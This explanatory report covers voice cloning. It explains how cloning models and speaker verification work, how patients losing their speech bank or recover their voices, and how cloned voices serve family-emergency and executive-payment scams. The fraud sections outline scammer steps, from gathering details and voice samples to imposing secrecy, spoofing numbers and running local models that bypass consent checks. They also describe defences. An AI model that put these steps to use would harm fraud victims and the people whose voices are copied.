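# Consent and identity safeguards when AI copies a specific person's voice

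## What does it take to copy a voice, and how is a copy compared with the original?

A voice clone is a speech model, or a setting of one, that can say any text in the voice of a particular real person. Companies sell cloning for audiobooks, dubbing and video, and several research groups give away models that can clone a voice from a few seconds of recorded speech. People who are losing their speech to illness or surgery use clones to keep their own voice, while fraudsters use them to impersonate others. The checks that providers, banks and legislatures introduce to stop fraud usually hinder patients too.

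Allen Braude describes the patient's side in *How AI Gave Me My Voice Back*. Braude, a communications manager in Toronto, began to have trouble pronouncing his r's in 2023. In 2025 doctors diagnosed amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a progressive disease of the nerves that control muscles, including those used for speech. He gathered recordings from before the illness, such as a long presentation and several film-festival interviews, and a friend edited them down to 48 minutes of his voice alone. He uploaded the file to ElevenLabs, an American company that sells synthetic speech, and had a clone two days later. Nobody can understand his natural speech now, so he types into a phone app and the clone speaks for him, as it did when he gave his wedding vows.

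*Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) describes a call that Deborah Del Mastro, of Martinez, California, received in May. The caller told her that a drug cartel had kidnapped her daughter, then played what sounded like the daughter sobbing for help. Over five hours, Del Mastro wired $5,400 to Mexico. Her daughter was at work the whole time. The police are investigating, and the main evidence that the voice was cloned is that Del Mastro recognised it as her daughter’s.

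### What a listener recognises

Pitch is the most obvious cue to who is speaking. It follows the rate at which the vocal folds vibrate, and *Behind a Voice There is a Speaker* (Pinheiro, 2025) puts the average at about 120 cycles a second for men and 220 for women. Listeners also use formants, the frequencies that a particular throat and mouth amplify. Formants supply much of a voice's timbre, the quality that lets a listener tell two people apart when both sing the same note. Pitch and formants come largely from anatomy, but listeners also use accent and rhythm, which come from habit. Braude noticed that his clone had his cadence and his way of forming certain sounds, and that it added "um" to his explanations unprompted.

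Cloning tools let researchers measure how much each kind of cue matters. Santos, Kapadia and Feinberg (2025), in *Hearing people speak in different accents biases voice discrimination*, took British, Polish and Mandarin accents in English from one set of speakers and applied them to the voices of eight other people. A thousand participants then heard pairs of clips and judged whether one person or two had spoken. A shared underlying voice raised "same person" answers by about 62%, and a shared accent raised them by about 10%. Anatomy mattered more than accent in this test, but every clip was synthetic, and a conversion tool may not reproduce every feature of a living speaker's accent.

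*Familiarity and Voice Representation*, a 2017 research paper, reports that no study had yet identified a universal set of acoustic measurements for recognising any voice. Zarate, Tian and colleagues (2015), in *Multiple levels of linguistic and paralinguistic features contribute to voice recognition*, trained English speakers to recognise five people and found that they did better as the material moved from non-speech sounds towards English. Pinheiro adds that listeners take in a familiar voice as a whole and an unfamiliar one feature by feature. Partly for this reason, engineers now train a network to find the features instead of choosing them by hand.

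### From a recording to new speech

ZONOS3-Mini, a cloning model from the San Francisco company Zyphra, is a convenient example because its developers published the whole design. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes a process that begins with a reference recording of the person. A network called a speaker encoder reduces that recording to a speaker embedding, a list of 192 numbers that summarises how the voice sounds. The main model takes in the embedding and the text, which software has already split into word fragments, and predicts the speech one short frame at a time.

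The model predicts compressed codes, which a decoder then turns back into sound. Each second of speech has 15 frames, and each frame has ten codes chosen from tables of 4,096 entries. Each code takes 12 bits, so a second of speech takes 15 × 10 × 12 = 1,800 bits, far less than an ordinary phone call uses.

The model learned to copy voices by training on 6.1 million hours of speech. In most training examples, it received one clip of a speaker and had to predict another clip of the same speaker, so it could reduce its errors by keeping the same voice. After training, it needs only a new reference to copy a new person. This method can go wrong. *BanglaBox* (Ahmed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) adapted an English model to Bangla and found that the model could lower its training error by reproducing the opening of the reference, largely ignoring the embedding. Excluding the first three seconds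 from the error calculation raised the similarity between clone and speaker from 0.51 to 0.627, on a scale explained below.

A list of 192 numbers doesn't capture everything about a voice, so some systems also feed the model the reference audio. *Confucius4-TTS* (2026) describes a model that can work from the embedding alone, which leaves it freer in rhythm and style, or continue the reference recording as though the speaker had gone on talking, which gives a closer match. *Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues, 2026) reports on a commercial Turkish system that first used continuation for its clones and drew complaints about missing words. Over 200 test passages, the clones skipped 21.9% of the words, compared with 1.7% when the reference was used only to set the voice. In that system, continuation gave no closer match on clean recordings.

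Most cloning systems also copy the sound of the microphone and the room along with the voice (HeyGen Research, 2026, *HeyGen Voice*), so a clone made from a phone recording sounds like a phone recording. This hardly matters to a caller posing as a relative on the telephone, but it matters a good deal to a patient whose only surviving recordings come from an old camcorder.

### Instant clones, professional clones and live conversion

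An instant clone uses a few seconds of reference speech and no further training. A professional clone, such as Braude's, uses extra training on many minutes of one person's speech. The Alania-2 system offers both, and its professional version needs one to five minutes of speech, which is at the low end for this kind of clone. The training adjusts a small add-on to the main model and takes about two minutes on a single data-centre chip. Across four speakers, the average similarity to genuine recordings was 0.66 for instant clones and 0.77 for professional ones.

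Voice conversion software takes one person's speech, instead of text, and outputs the same words in another person's voice. In *X-VC*, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a converter that can copy a speaker who was not in its training data. It computes the target speaker's characteristics once, before the conversation, and then converts incoming speech in chunks of 120 milliseconds. The total delay is about 0.3 seconds (240 milliseconds waiting for audio and 58 computing on one graphics card), which is short enough for a phone conversation. *Zero-VC* (2026) reports a converter that needs no graphics card and processes a second of speech in 63 milliseconds on a server's main processor. A fraudster with a converter can answer unexpected questions without typing. Because a converter needs speech as input, a person who can no longer speak needs text-to-speech instead.

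Developers now say that an instant clone needs three seconds of audio. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026), for example, gives this figure for models that anyone may download and use. Longer recordings make the copy more similar to the original, up to a point. In BanglaBox, going from five seconds to ten raised similarity from 0.58 to 0.627. Saygili and colleagues tested recordings of 5 to 120 seconds, and similarity rose from 0.56 at five seconds to between 0.64 and 0.67 at twenty to thirty. Beyond that the system broke down, and at two minutes most of its output was unintelligible. Other models may not have the same limit.

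The quality of a recording matters as much as its length. Using the cleanest twenty seconds of a recording worked better than using the first twenty, and background noise only 12 decibels below the speech made the Turkish model skip between 29% and 49% of the words. Poor material can still be enough. An AFP story in Space Daily describes a British woman with motor neurone disease (ALS) whose new voice was made from eight muffled seconds of a 1990s home video with a television on in the background. The firm had originally asked her for an hour of audio.

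Voice copying can now also run on ordinary consumer devices. ZONOS3-Mini generates speech in real time on a Pixel 9 phone and a MacBook Air, and Zyphra has released the model itself. A patient can therefore have a private copy of a voice that works offline, but a fraudster can also make one without a provider's supervision, bypassing any consent check on a company's website.

### Putting a number on likeness

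Embeddings do a second job. Because each is a list of numbers, software can compare two recordings by comparing their lists, and the usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos = (a·b) / (|a||b|)

Here a·b is the sum of the products of the two lists' matching entries, and |a|, the length of a, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The score is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

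In a simplified example, each embedding has two numbers instead of 192. The voice on file is a = (0.6, 0.8), and two new recordings give b = (0.8, 0.6) and c = (1, 0). All three have length 1, so dividing by the lengths changes nothing. The score for b against a is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, and the score for c is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.60. A system that accepts scores of 0.7 or more accepts b and rejects c.

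Speaker verification software decides in this way whether a recording matches the enrolled voice of the person the speaker claims to be, and the threshold of 0.7 determines which mistakes it makes. The false acceptance rate is the share of impostors it accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of genuine speakers it refuses. Suppose five genuine attempts score 0.96, 0.90, 0.81, 0.74 and 0.62, and five impostor attempts score 0.71, 0.60, 0.48, 0.35 and 0.20.

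| Threshold | Genuine speakers refused | Impostors accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 of 5 (0%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| 0.7 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.8 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |

Raising the threshold means accepting fewer impostors but rejecting more genuine speakers. The value at which the two error rates are equal, here 20%, is called the equal error rate, and researchers quote it because it summarizes a system's accuracy in one figure. A system doesn't have to operate at that point. A bank worried about theft would set the threshold higher, and would then reject more customers whose voices have changed through illness.

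Saygili and colleagues describe their company's check that whoever orders a professional clone sounds like the uploaded recordings. At a similarity threshold of 0.45, they report 0.5% false rejection and 0.45% false acceptance. The false acceptance rate is based on 2,460 pairs of different speakers. The false rejection rate is based on 84 pairs of recordings from 13 people. One error in 84 would be 1.2%, so 0.5% cannot be a simple count of errors and is best read as "very few". The impostors in this test were people speaking in their own voices, not clones. The company's instant clones averaged about 0.65 against genuine recordings of the people they copied, well above the threshold.

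Similarity scores from different voice encoders are not on the same scale. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) paired each of 220 speakers with the most similar-sounding other speaker in the group, and these pairs of different people averaged 0.6 on the encoder used in the study. A score of 0.6 would count as the same person on the Turkish company's scale. Arshad cites a test by the security firm McAfee in which three seconds of audio produced an "85% match", which is hard to interpret without knowing the scoring method.

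A clone can score higher on similarity than a genuine recording of the same person. Clark and colleagues compared reference clips with a second genuine recording of the same speaker, and the scores averaged 73.8 out of 100. Their clones averaged 81.2, and two rival models reached 83.1. One reason may be that a clone imitates one particular clip, while a second recording of the person may differ in microphone or mood. Consistent with this, an early version of the model scored 58.0 against the clip it was copying but only 52.2 against a different recording of the same speaker. Developers also now train directly for the score. The last stage of ZONOS3-Mini's training rewarded similarity as measured by the same software that later graded it. That explains little of the gap here, since the clones already averaged 79.8 before this reward was added. On the noisier everyday recordings, however, the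 genuine second clips scored higher than the clones, at 79.3 against 77.3.

### Synthetic, matching, authorised

A similarity score is used to judge whose voice is in a recording. A separate tool, a spoof detector, tries to distinguish live human speech from speech that has been synthesised, converted or replayed. Neither one shows whether the person agreed.

Barrington and colleagues used instant clones of 220 speakers to test separately whether listeners heard a clone as the same person and whether they heard it as real. In the first test, 304 people heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was real and the other was that speaker's clone, they answered "same" about 80% of the time. When the clips came from two real people who sounded alike, the typical listener answered "same" on only 11% of trials, so listeners were not simply giving that answer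 to every pair. In the second test, another 300 people judged whether single clips were real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, and mistook about a third of the real voices for AI-generated ones.

None of these listeners knew the speakers. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* suggests that a clone that fools strangers might be less convincing to a partner or close friend, who remembers the voice in much more detail. That is plausible, but Del Mastro heard only a few sobbed words on a phone while a man shouted orders at her, and few relatives would listen at their best under those conditions. Kimberly Hyun, a marketing professor who studies voice and persuasion, told Arshad that a familiar timbre lowers the listener's guard, which would work against the person who knows the voice best.

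The sound of a voice does not show whether its owner permitted its use. Braude's vows and the kidnapper's recording (if it was a clone) were both synthetic and both matched a real person, so a perfect spoof detector would flag both and perfect speaker verification would accept both. A thief who plays back a genuine recording of a bank customer is using real speech that matches the customer, who never meant it for that purpose. The two built-in voices of Alania-2 are synthetic and belong to nobody, so there is no one to ask. Permission also has limits, since Braude agreed only to a clone that says what he types. If a stranger typed something on his phone, the authorised clone would speak words that were not his.

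## How do people who are losing their speech keep their own voice?

A patient's options depend mostly on how much warning they get before losing speech. ALS usually gives some, because it most often begins in the arms. *Stage-Based Communication Rehabilitation in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis (ALS)*, a 2025 review, puts the best time to record between diagnosis and the first weakness in the mouth and throat. Most patients will eventually need the recording. *Communication Support for People with ALS*, a 2011 review, cites a Nebraska database in which about 95% of people with the disease became unable to speak before they died. Seed Daily reports a lower figure from Britain's Motor Neurone Disease Association, that eight in ten people have voice difficulties after diagnosis. The British figure should be the higher one, since difficulty ought to be more common than total loss, but it may not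 cover the whole course of the illness as the Nebraska figure does.

Slowing speech predicts fairly well when a patient will become hard to understand. *Management of Dysarthria in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* (2025) recommends introducing a communication aid once the rate falls below 100 words a minute. People with multiple system atrophy, a rarer degenerative brain disease that affects movement and blood pressure, also tend to lose clear speech gradually, so the advice to record early applies to them too.

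Some people lose their speech in a day, through surgery. A laryngectomy removes the larynx, including the vocal folds. Patients can still mouth words but have no source of sound, and many use an electrolarynx, a vibrating device held against the neck that makes speech sound flat and buzzing. A glossectomy removes part or all of the tongue, which leaves the sound source intact but makes it hard to shape sound into words. These patients know the date of the operation but may have only hours or days to record their voices.

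Dysphonia is a disorder of the voice itself. In spasmodic dysphonia, muscles in the larynx contract involuntarily during speech, so the voice strains, breaks or turns breathy. The condition usually lasts for life, but it does not affect the tongue or lips and does not spread as ALS does. Doctors commonly treat it with botulinum toxin injections every few months. The voice may improve and worsen between injections, so people can often choose a good day to record. They can still form words, so voice conversion may suit them better than a system that reads out text.

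Other people with dysphonia lose their voice almost entirely. UC Davis' *Restoring Voices—and Identity—with Neuroengineering* describes a woman whose vocal cords had stopped working and who said in a hoarse whisper that her vocation had depended on her voice. Researchers there record electrical signals from facial muscles and convert them into natural-sounding speech, which doesn't require a working larynx. Most research on preserving voices has focused on ALS, so people with dysphonia largely have to reason from other patients' results.

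### Recording before the voice goes

Message banking uses a person's own recordings instead of a synthetic voice. The patient records words, jokes or whole stories and later imports the files into a communication aid, which plays them back. In *Voice Preservation*, a 2024 set of slides for the ALS Association, an American charity, Nilson points out that the messages sound exactly like the person but that nobody can record every sentence they will need. The Kent and Medway Communication and Assistive Technology service (KM CAT), a National Health Service team in England, suggests recording greetings, family names, catchphrases and sounds such as a laugh or a sigh. Its *Guidance to help support your patient with voice and message banking* (2025) recommends keeping the files as WAV or MP3 in several places. Some communication apps can record messages but may not let the user export them, so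 a patient who changes apps could lose them.

Traditional voice banking takes more work at the start, but it lets patients say anything they can type. The patient reads aloud a set list of sentences that together contain the necessary combinations of sounds. A company builds a synthetic voice from the recordings, and the patient downloads it to a communication aid. Nilson says the lists range from 50 to 1,800 sentences and warns that the voice can sound robotic.

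Georgina, a therapist at KM CAT, copied her own voice with three services so that patients could hear the results. Recording 50 sentences for Acapela took her 15 minutes, and recording 300 for SpeakUnique took just over two hours. For ElevenLabs, she talked into an iPad about various topics for about ten minutes. Her voice was healthy, and two hours of reading aloud would be much harder for someone whose speech muscles already tire.

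KM CAT tells therapists that the finished voice will resemble the recorded one, including any slurring, so it advises undecided patients to record at least ten minutes anyway and decide later. *Banking on My Voice*, a 2025 account by a person with motor neurone disease, illustrates why people delay. The writer had convinced themselves that their voice would stay stable, and regrets not starting sooner. A speech pathologist still helped them make a clone from an archive recording.

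### Old recordings, repaired voices and donors

Cloning from existing recordings helps people who didn't record their voice for this purpose before losing their speech. Tim Green, a former American football player and broadcaster with ALS, had plenty of old recordings, and he now presents a podcast in a voice he made from them. Sarah Ezekiel, a British artist, had almost none, but eight muffled seconds of home video were enough to clone her voice. Rowe (2025), in *AI helps UK woman rediscover lost voice after 25 years*, reports that she was 34 and pregnant with her second child when she learned that she had motor neurone disease.

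Her case shows that very little audio can be enough, but not how often it is, because a newspaper is unlikely to report on a clip that produced nothing usable. Even recordings made in good conditions can be unusable. Dange, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *The tongue may not move, but the voice will*, recorded 34 patients with tongue cancer in a sound-treated hospital room before surgery, and had to discard eight of the recordings.

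When the only recordings date from after the patient's speech began to slur, some companies offer to repair the voice by combining those recordings with samples from other speakers. The result is easier to understand but loses some likeness to the original voice, because the more the illness has changed the speech, the more the company has to borrow from other speakers. Without an older recording, only people who remember the voice can judge whether the repair is accurate.

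Voice conversion software can use a laryngectomy patient's electrolarynx speech as its input, so the patient can keep talking instead of typing. Nishio, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *A Voice Conversion System from Electrolarynx Speech to Preoperative Patient's Speech*, converted one patient's buzzing speech into the patient's voice from before the operation. Their "Save the Voice Project" includes an iPhone and iPad app that lets patients record themselves before surgery. *Restoration of Acoustic Identity via Artificial Intelligence-Driven Neural Voice Conversion*, a 2026 report, gives an average naturalness score of 4.2 out of 5 for converted speech from 12 laryngectomy patients. Both samples are small, and a naturalness score does not measure whether a spouse would recognise the voice.

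People who have no usable recordings, or who have never spoken, can use a donated voice. A sibling or close friend, usually unpaid, records themselves reading aloud, and a company builds the voice from the recordings. Some companies blend several donors into a new voice that belongs to none of them. The user can change its speed and pitch. KM CAT advises patients to settle payment and choose the company themselves, and to hold the login and password so that they officially own the voice. A donor therefore gives up some control over a voice that may sound much like their own, and has to consent to that as well as to the recording.

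### Four services compared

The MND Association's chart *Voice banking services*, last revised in October 2025, covers the services British patients are most likely to come across. The prices below are for people paying for themselves, except where the table mentions the charity.

| Service | Speech needed | Cost | Use without internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | 30 seconds for an instant clone, at least 10 minutes for a professional one | Free with a code from the charity | Only for phrases downloaded earlier |
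| Acapela My Own Voice | 50 phrases, about 8 to 10 minutes | About £90 a year or £895 outright; free with charity funding | Yes |
| Apple Personal Voice | 150 recordings | Free | Not stated |
| SpeakUnique | 125 sentences or 2 minutes of existing audio | £175 to build a voice, £250 to repair one, £300 to design one; free with charity funding | Not stated |

An ElevenLabs voice needs an internet connection to speak new text, so a patient in a hospital ward with poor reception has only the phrases saved in advance. The text of everything the patient says also passes through the company's computers, including what they say to a doctor or spouse. Acapela's voices run on the device and avoid both problems.

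A patient who can move only their eyes also needs a voice that works with an eye-controlled device. In 2024 Nilson listed poor integration with such devices as a drawback of AI clones. By October 2025 the chart listed eight communication programs that work with ElevenLabs, besides the company's own apps. Apple's voices run only on Apple hardware, and Nilson notes that few eye-gaze systems do. She suggests making a second voice with another provider, if necessary from the recordings the patient made for Apple. The choice can also depend on language. The chart lists 32 languages for ElevenLabs and 25 languages and regional varieties for Acapela, but only English and Mandarin for Apple and only English for SpeakUnique.

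The charity's offer covers motor neurone disease. KM CAT lists other charities that fund voice banking, including the MSA Trust for multiple system atrophy, and suggests that cancer patients try the Mouth Cancer Foundation or Macmillan. KM CAT lists none for dysphonia. ElevenLabs has since widened its free programme to any diagnosis that causes permanent voice loss, but someone whose voice comes and goes may not qualify.

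### Does having one's own voice help?

People who lose their speech readily use communication aids if somebody offers them in time. According to the 2011 review, about 72% of men and 74% of women with ALS accepted a recommended device before 1996. A later report put acceptance at 96% among patients whose clinicians had tracked their speaking rate and referred them promptly. Those figures mostly concern aids with a stranger's voice, so they are evidence that people want to speak, but only weak evidence of whose voice they prefer.

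Hyppa-Martin and colleagues, whose work Dange and colleagues summarise, compared two kinds of synthetic voice made from recordings that people with ALS had banked. The older kind joins together pieces of recorded speech, and the newer kind uses a neural network adapted to the speaker. In listener tests, the neural voices were more intelligible, more natural and more like the original speaker.

In the tongue-cancer study, researchers asked the patients themselves. After they discarded poor recordings, 26 patients remained, who spoke Kannada, Indian English, Tamil or Hindi. Each had talked about their daily life and family, for an average of 41 seconds. An open-source model cloned each voice from a 10- to 12-second extract in about half an hour, on a hospital workstation with no internet connection. The clones' similarity scores on three speaker encoders averaged 0.97, 0.93 and 0.81. For context,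 the researchers compared each clone with other stretches of the patient's own recording and with the other patients' voices. Most clones scored about as high as the patient's own speech.

At the first visit after surgery, patients and relatives listened to the clones and rated them from 1 to 5. Patients gave an average of 4.5 on questions about identity, such as whether they would recognise the voice as theirs, but they were much less comfortable hearing it. Their individual scores for emotional acceptance, which covers comfort and distress, average 2.5, and only two of the 26 patients rated it above the midpoint. Willingness to use the voice or recommend it averaged 3.5. Relatives scored the clones about half a point higher than patients did on emotional acceptance, willingness to use or recommend the voice, naturalness and similarity.

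Patients could recognise a clone as their own voice and still find it uncomfortable, so likeness alone may not make a clone beneficial. Hearing one's old voice weeks after losing it may be painful, and the discomfort may fade. The researchers had not validated their questionnaire, and each patient answered it only once. Of the 26 operations, 21 removed about half of the tongue, so many of these patients may still have had some speech. Nobody in the study used a clone to hold a conversation, and the team did not measure quality of life. *Prognostic Value of Primary Total Glossectomy in Tongue Cancer*, a 2025 review, mentions a similar unpublished pilot with 30 patients having mouth-cancer surgery.

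InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює голоси людей, які більше не можуть говорити* (2026) summarises, in Ukrainian, a Science News report on Jules Rodriguez, an American with ALS. Traditional voice banking had given him an unnatural-sounding voice. In June 2024 he made a clone with ElevenLabs, and his wife cried when she heard it. Rodriguez had not wanted a tracheostomy, an opening in the windpipe for a breathing tube, because it would end his natural speech. After his health worsened that summer, he changed his mind and had the operation on 1 October. The following month he performed stand-up comedy in his cloned voice at a local club.

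His wife said the clone was one of several things that made it possible to consider the operation. Karina Nagin, who runs Bridging Voice, a charity that helps people with ALS use communication technology, said other patients had also reconsidered decisions about their care after getting a clone. If that happens often, it would matter far more than ratings of how natural the voice sounds. But people whose health is failing reconsider such decisions for many reasons, and a charity that provides the technology will hear mostly from those it helped.

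The only large number available has the same problem. Noel, in *Watch the 11 Voices Docuseries*, writes for ElevenLabs that its programme has helped about 7,000 people reclaim their voices, through 25 partner organisations. ElevenLabs had announced free licences for people with ALS and a goal of a million voices in *Our Impact Program aims to empower 1 million people*. The 7,000 are probably people who received a voice. The figure doesn't show how many still use it, how many applied and failed, or how many would have done equally well with a good generic voice. To answer the last question, researchers would have to give some patients their own voice and others a stranger's voice of the same quality, then follow both groups in daily life. Neither the company's films nor the hospital studies make that comparison.

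A clone also doesn't speed up the slowest part of communicating, which is typing the message. Braude writes that by the time he has typed a reply, the conversation has often moved on, and that at noisy parties he mostly nods or gives a thumbs up. Rodriguez types with his eyes, which is even slower and takes concentration. *How People Living With Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis Use Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition* reports that many people with ALS keep using their natural speech even when others struggle to understand it, because spelling out a message takes so long.

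### Speaking through an implant

Researchers at the University of California, Davis, have addressed the speed problem by taking words directly from the brain. In 2023 a surgeon implanted four arrays, with 256 electrodes in total, in the speech area of Casey Harrell, a man with ALS whose speech hardly anyone could understand. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) covers almost two years of use.

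The electrodes record the activity of brain cells while Harrell tries to speak. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates which of the 39 basic sounds of American English he is attempting. Language models then turn these sounds into the most likely words from a vocabulary of 125,000. The words appear on a screen, and at the end of the sentence a speech model can read them aloud in a voice the team matched to how Harrell sounded before his illness.

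Harrell used the system for more than 3,800 hours at home and produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute. Before that he had managed 6.3 words a minute with a head-controlled mouse and 6.8 through an assistant who had learned to understand him. Ordinary conversation runs at about 150 words a minute. He became faster when he stopped trying to make sound and only moved his face, which he also found less tiring, but the system was then somewhat less accurate. When he repeated sentences from a screen, it got over 99% of the words right at about 31 words a minute if he spoke aloud, and 96.5% at about 50 if he mouthed them.

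His own conversations were harder to decode. Harrell rated 92% of his sentences as at least mostly correct, a much looser standard than the one used in the test. That figure includes 53% that the system got exactly right, 13% that Harrell corrected himself, and 26% that were only mostly correct. One sentence he rated mostly correct read "very decision because you will see so many jokes". If the speech output is on, the system says a sentence like that in his own voice, even though he never meant to say it.

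The system is still a research device. Harrell's wife cleans the sockets on his head and connects the cables each morning, and he and his carers estimate that the daily setup takes about 20 minutes. The computers fill a cart that never leaves the house. After he finishes a sentence, the newer software typically takes 1.8 seconds to finalize the text, and more than five seconds if the sentence is long. The study had one participant. Cassella (2026), in *Brain Implant Lets Man With Severe Paralysis Speak in His Own Voice*, notes that the researchers have varying degrees of investment in the technology.

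Card and colleagues mainly measured decoding, so their results provide little evidence of what the restored voice adds. In UC Davis Health's *Brain-computer interface enables independent, accurate communication for man living with ALS* (2026), Harrell says he loves watching his wife's eyes when she hears it, and that it lets his daughter, who barely remembers, hear what he used to sound like. The faster conversation matters to him too. In *Living life through a brain-computer interface*, by Harrell and Card, he describes reading to his daughter and helping her with problems at school. He would like the next version to be portable and wireless, and to turn brain activity into voice without producing text first.

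Converting brain activity directly into speech already works in experiments. Scientific American's *Brain Implant Lets Man with ALS Speak and Sing* describes a system that turned a man's brain activity into sound almost at once, so that he could raise his tone for a question, stress a chosen word and sing. In November 2026 the Davis team announced further results, which The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026) reported ahead of a neuroscience conference. The team had translated a 46-year-old man's brain signals directly into intelligible speech, and a 58-year-old woman, a trained singer who had gradually lost her voice to ALS, sang a musical scale. These were experiments in the laboratory's programme, whereas Harrell's two years of conversation at home relied on the text-based system.

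## How are copied voices used for fraud, and how often?

Frauds that use a cloned voice are mostly old scams. Callers posed as arrested grandsons and impatient bosses long before anyone could copy a voice. Benda (2026), who testified to a US Senate committee for the American Bankers Association, argues that generative AI leaves the traditional scams in place and makes them cheaper to launch and easier to believe. The clone may have to convince the victim for only a minute or two, and the rest of the scam relies on fear, authority and haste.

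### A family emergency call

Scammers first look for someone with money and the name of a person that target loves. Benda lists their sources as social media, obituaries, data brokers, hacked accounts and records of earlier scams. A caller who knows that a grandson is travelling, and where, sounds credible even before using the copied voice. This stage is hard to interrupt because families can post less but cannot take back an obituary or a leaked database.

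Next the scammer needs a voice sample. Anyone who posts videos has probably published more speech than instant cloning requires. An imperfect clone can be enough, because a frightened relative would say little and a phone line hides many flaws. A cloning company can prevent the copy by requiring the speaker's consent, unless the scammer runs a model on their own computer.

The "relative" then claims to be in jail, in hospital or held by kidnappers. Often a second person takes over as a lawyer, police officer or doctor, so the cloned voice has to be convincing for only a few sentences. The callers tell the victim to pay at once and keep it secret from the family. Secrecy protects the scammer because the victim could end the scam by hanging up and calling the real relative on a number the family already has, as Deborah Del Mastro could have done. A later section covers call-backs. The number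 on the screen is weak evidence of who is calling. In a bank survey that Benda cites, two banks reported that 40% of the calls that seemed to come from their own numbers were spoofed, meaning that the caller had faked the number.

The last chance to stop the scam is when the victim pays, which may be by bank transfer, cryptocurrency, or cash that a courier collects from the door. Banks train their staff to notice large withdrawals, first-time payees and customers who are taking instructions over the phone, but scammers coach victims to lie about what the money is for. Acting quickly after a transfer can still save the money, but cash cannot be frozen. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that an FBI team tried to freeze $1.16 billion of fraudulent transfers in 2025 and succeeded with 58% of it.

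### An order from the boss

In the business version of this fraud, the caller targets an employee who can send money and imitates an executive whom that employee would not want to question. Company websites often identify both people, and recordings of the executive's interviews and conference talks make a good voice sample easy to find.

Criminals usually use a copied voice to support other messages, such as emails. The FBI classifies this fraud as business email compromise, in which criminals take over or imitate email accounts, phone numbers or video meetings to get a payment sent. An employee who doubts an email may believe it after a call that sounds like the boss, although the same criminals sent the email and made the call. The caller adds a deadline and a reason for confidentiality, such as an unannounced acquisition.

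A cloned voice may even have a small advantage here. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* found that listeners rated AI-generated voices, including clones, as more dominant than human ones. However, the study removed breaths and hesitations from every clip, so the result may not apply to phone calls.

Companies also routinely make large, unusual transfers, so a fraudulent one stands out less than a pensioner's first cryptocurrency purchase. The best time to stop the fraud is before the transfer, with a rule that no voice or video call alone can authorise a payment. The employee rings back on the number in the company directory, or a second person approves the payment. Nobody then has to judge whether the voice sounds right, and a junior employee can refuse without accusing the boss of being an impostor.

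### What live conversion changed

Typed or prepared replies work when a scammer is impersonating a sobbing relative who says only a few words, but they make a long conversation awkward. Live voice conversion removes that limit. A 2025 study by the security company NCC Group concluded that people with limited skills and money can now obtain the tools for real-time cloning, according to Senator Margaret Hassan's 2026 letter for the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee.

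This matters most for executive fraud, in which an employee may well ask which account to use or why the invoice is late. It also weakens the advice to keep a suspicious caller talking. But the scammer still lacks the relative's memories, so asking about something the family has never posted online, or for a password its members agreed on in advance, works as well against a voice converter as against a recording.

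Software can also replace the human caller. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which ViKing, a system that connects a language model to a speech generator and a phone line, got sensitive information out of people at substantial rates. Such a system does not need to copy a particular person's voice, and it can make many calls at once, which a human using a voice converter cannot.

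### Can people hear the difference?

Listeners tested by Barrington and colleagues usually mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker, and recognised it as synthetic only about 60% of the time. The researchers made each clone from only two short recordings. Like scam victims, the listeners who judged identity did not know that any of the voices were synthetic. The clones were good but not perfect. When both clips were genuine recordings of one speaker, 59% of listeners answered "same" on every trial, but when one clip was a clone, only 27% did. Most listeners therefore doubted at least one clone, but they were taking part in an experiment and listening for differences between voices.

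Listeners were more accurate when the clips were longer and when the speaker was talking freely instead of reading. In a follow-up with 30 people, the typical listener judged 57% of scripted clips correctly and 77% of unscripted ones. The researchers suggest asking a suspicious caller open questions to draw out a longer conversation. The follow-up was too small to separate the effect of length from that of spontaneity. The clones were made with text-to-speech, which had to generate hesitations. A live voice converter starts with a real person's hesitations, so the advice may be less useful against it. Many listeners said they had relied on background noise, but it had no measurable effect on their accuracy.

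The largest study of the question, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 people who labelled clips as real or fake in an online game. The fakes came from 138 speech systems. Players recognised 71.2% of the fakes, about the same as the 72.9% in a similar study from 2021. They recognised only 61.3% of the fakes from commercial services, which is very close to what Barrington and colleagues found with ElevenLabs clones.

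Accuracy on genuine recordings fell much further, from 72.7% to 64.1%. Müller and Choong conclude that people have begun to distrust real speech. They may be right, but the 2026 game used different genuine recordings from the 2021 game, and some of them may sound stranger. The game also showed players the hardest fakes more often and told them after each clip whether they had been fooled, which could make anybody suspicious. If the distrust is real, it could lead people to hang up on a daughter who really is in hospital.

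Bhatti and colleagues tested voices in a setting closer to a scam. They wrote four openings for fraudulent calls, about bank fraud, tax, a lottery and a prize, and had AI voices and human speakers read them with "ums" in the same places. The 22 listeners were right 37.5% of the time, worse than guessing, and took most AI clips for human and most human clips for AI. With so few listeners and only two human speakers, the safest reading is that people couldn't tell the difference. The human speakers may have sounded artificial because they were reading a script with hesitations written into it. The AI voices were stock ones, so the study does not measure whether people recognise a copy of a specific person's voice.

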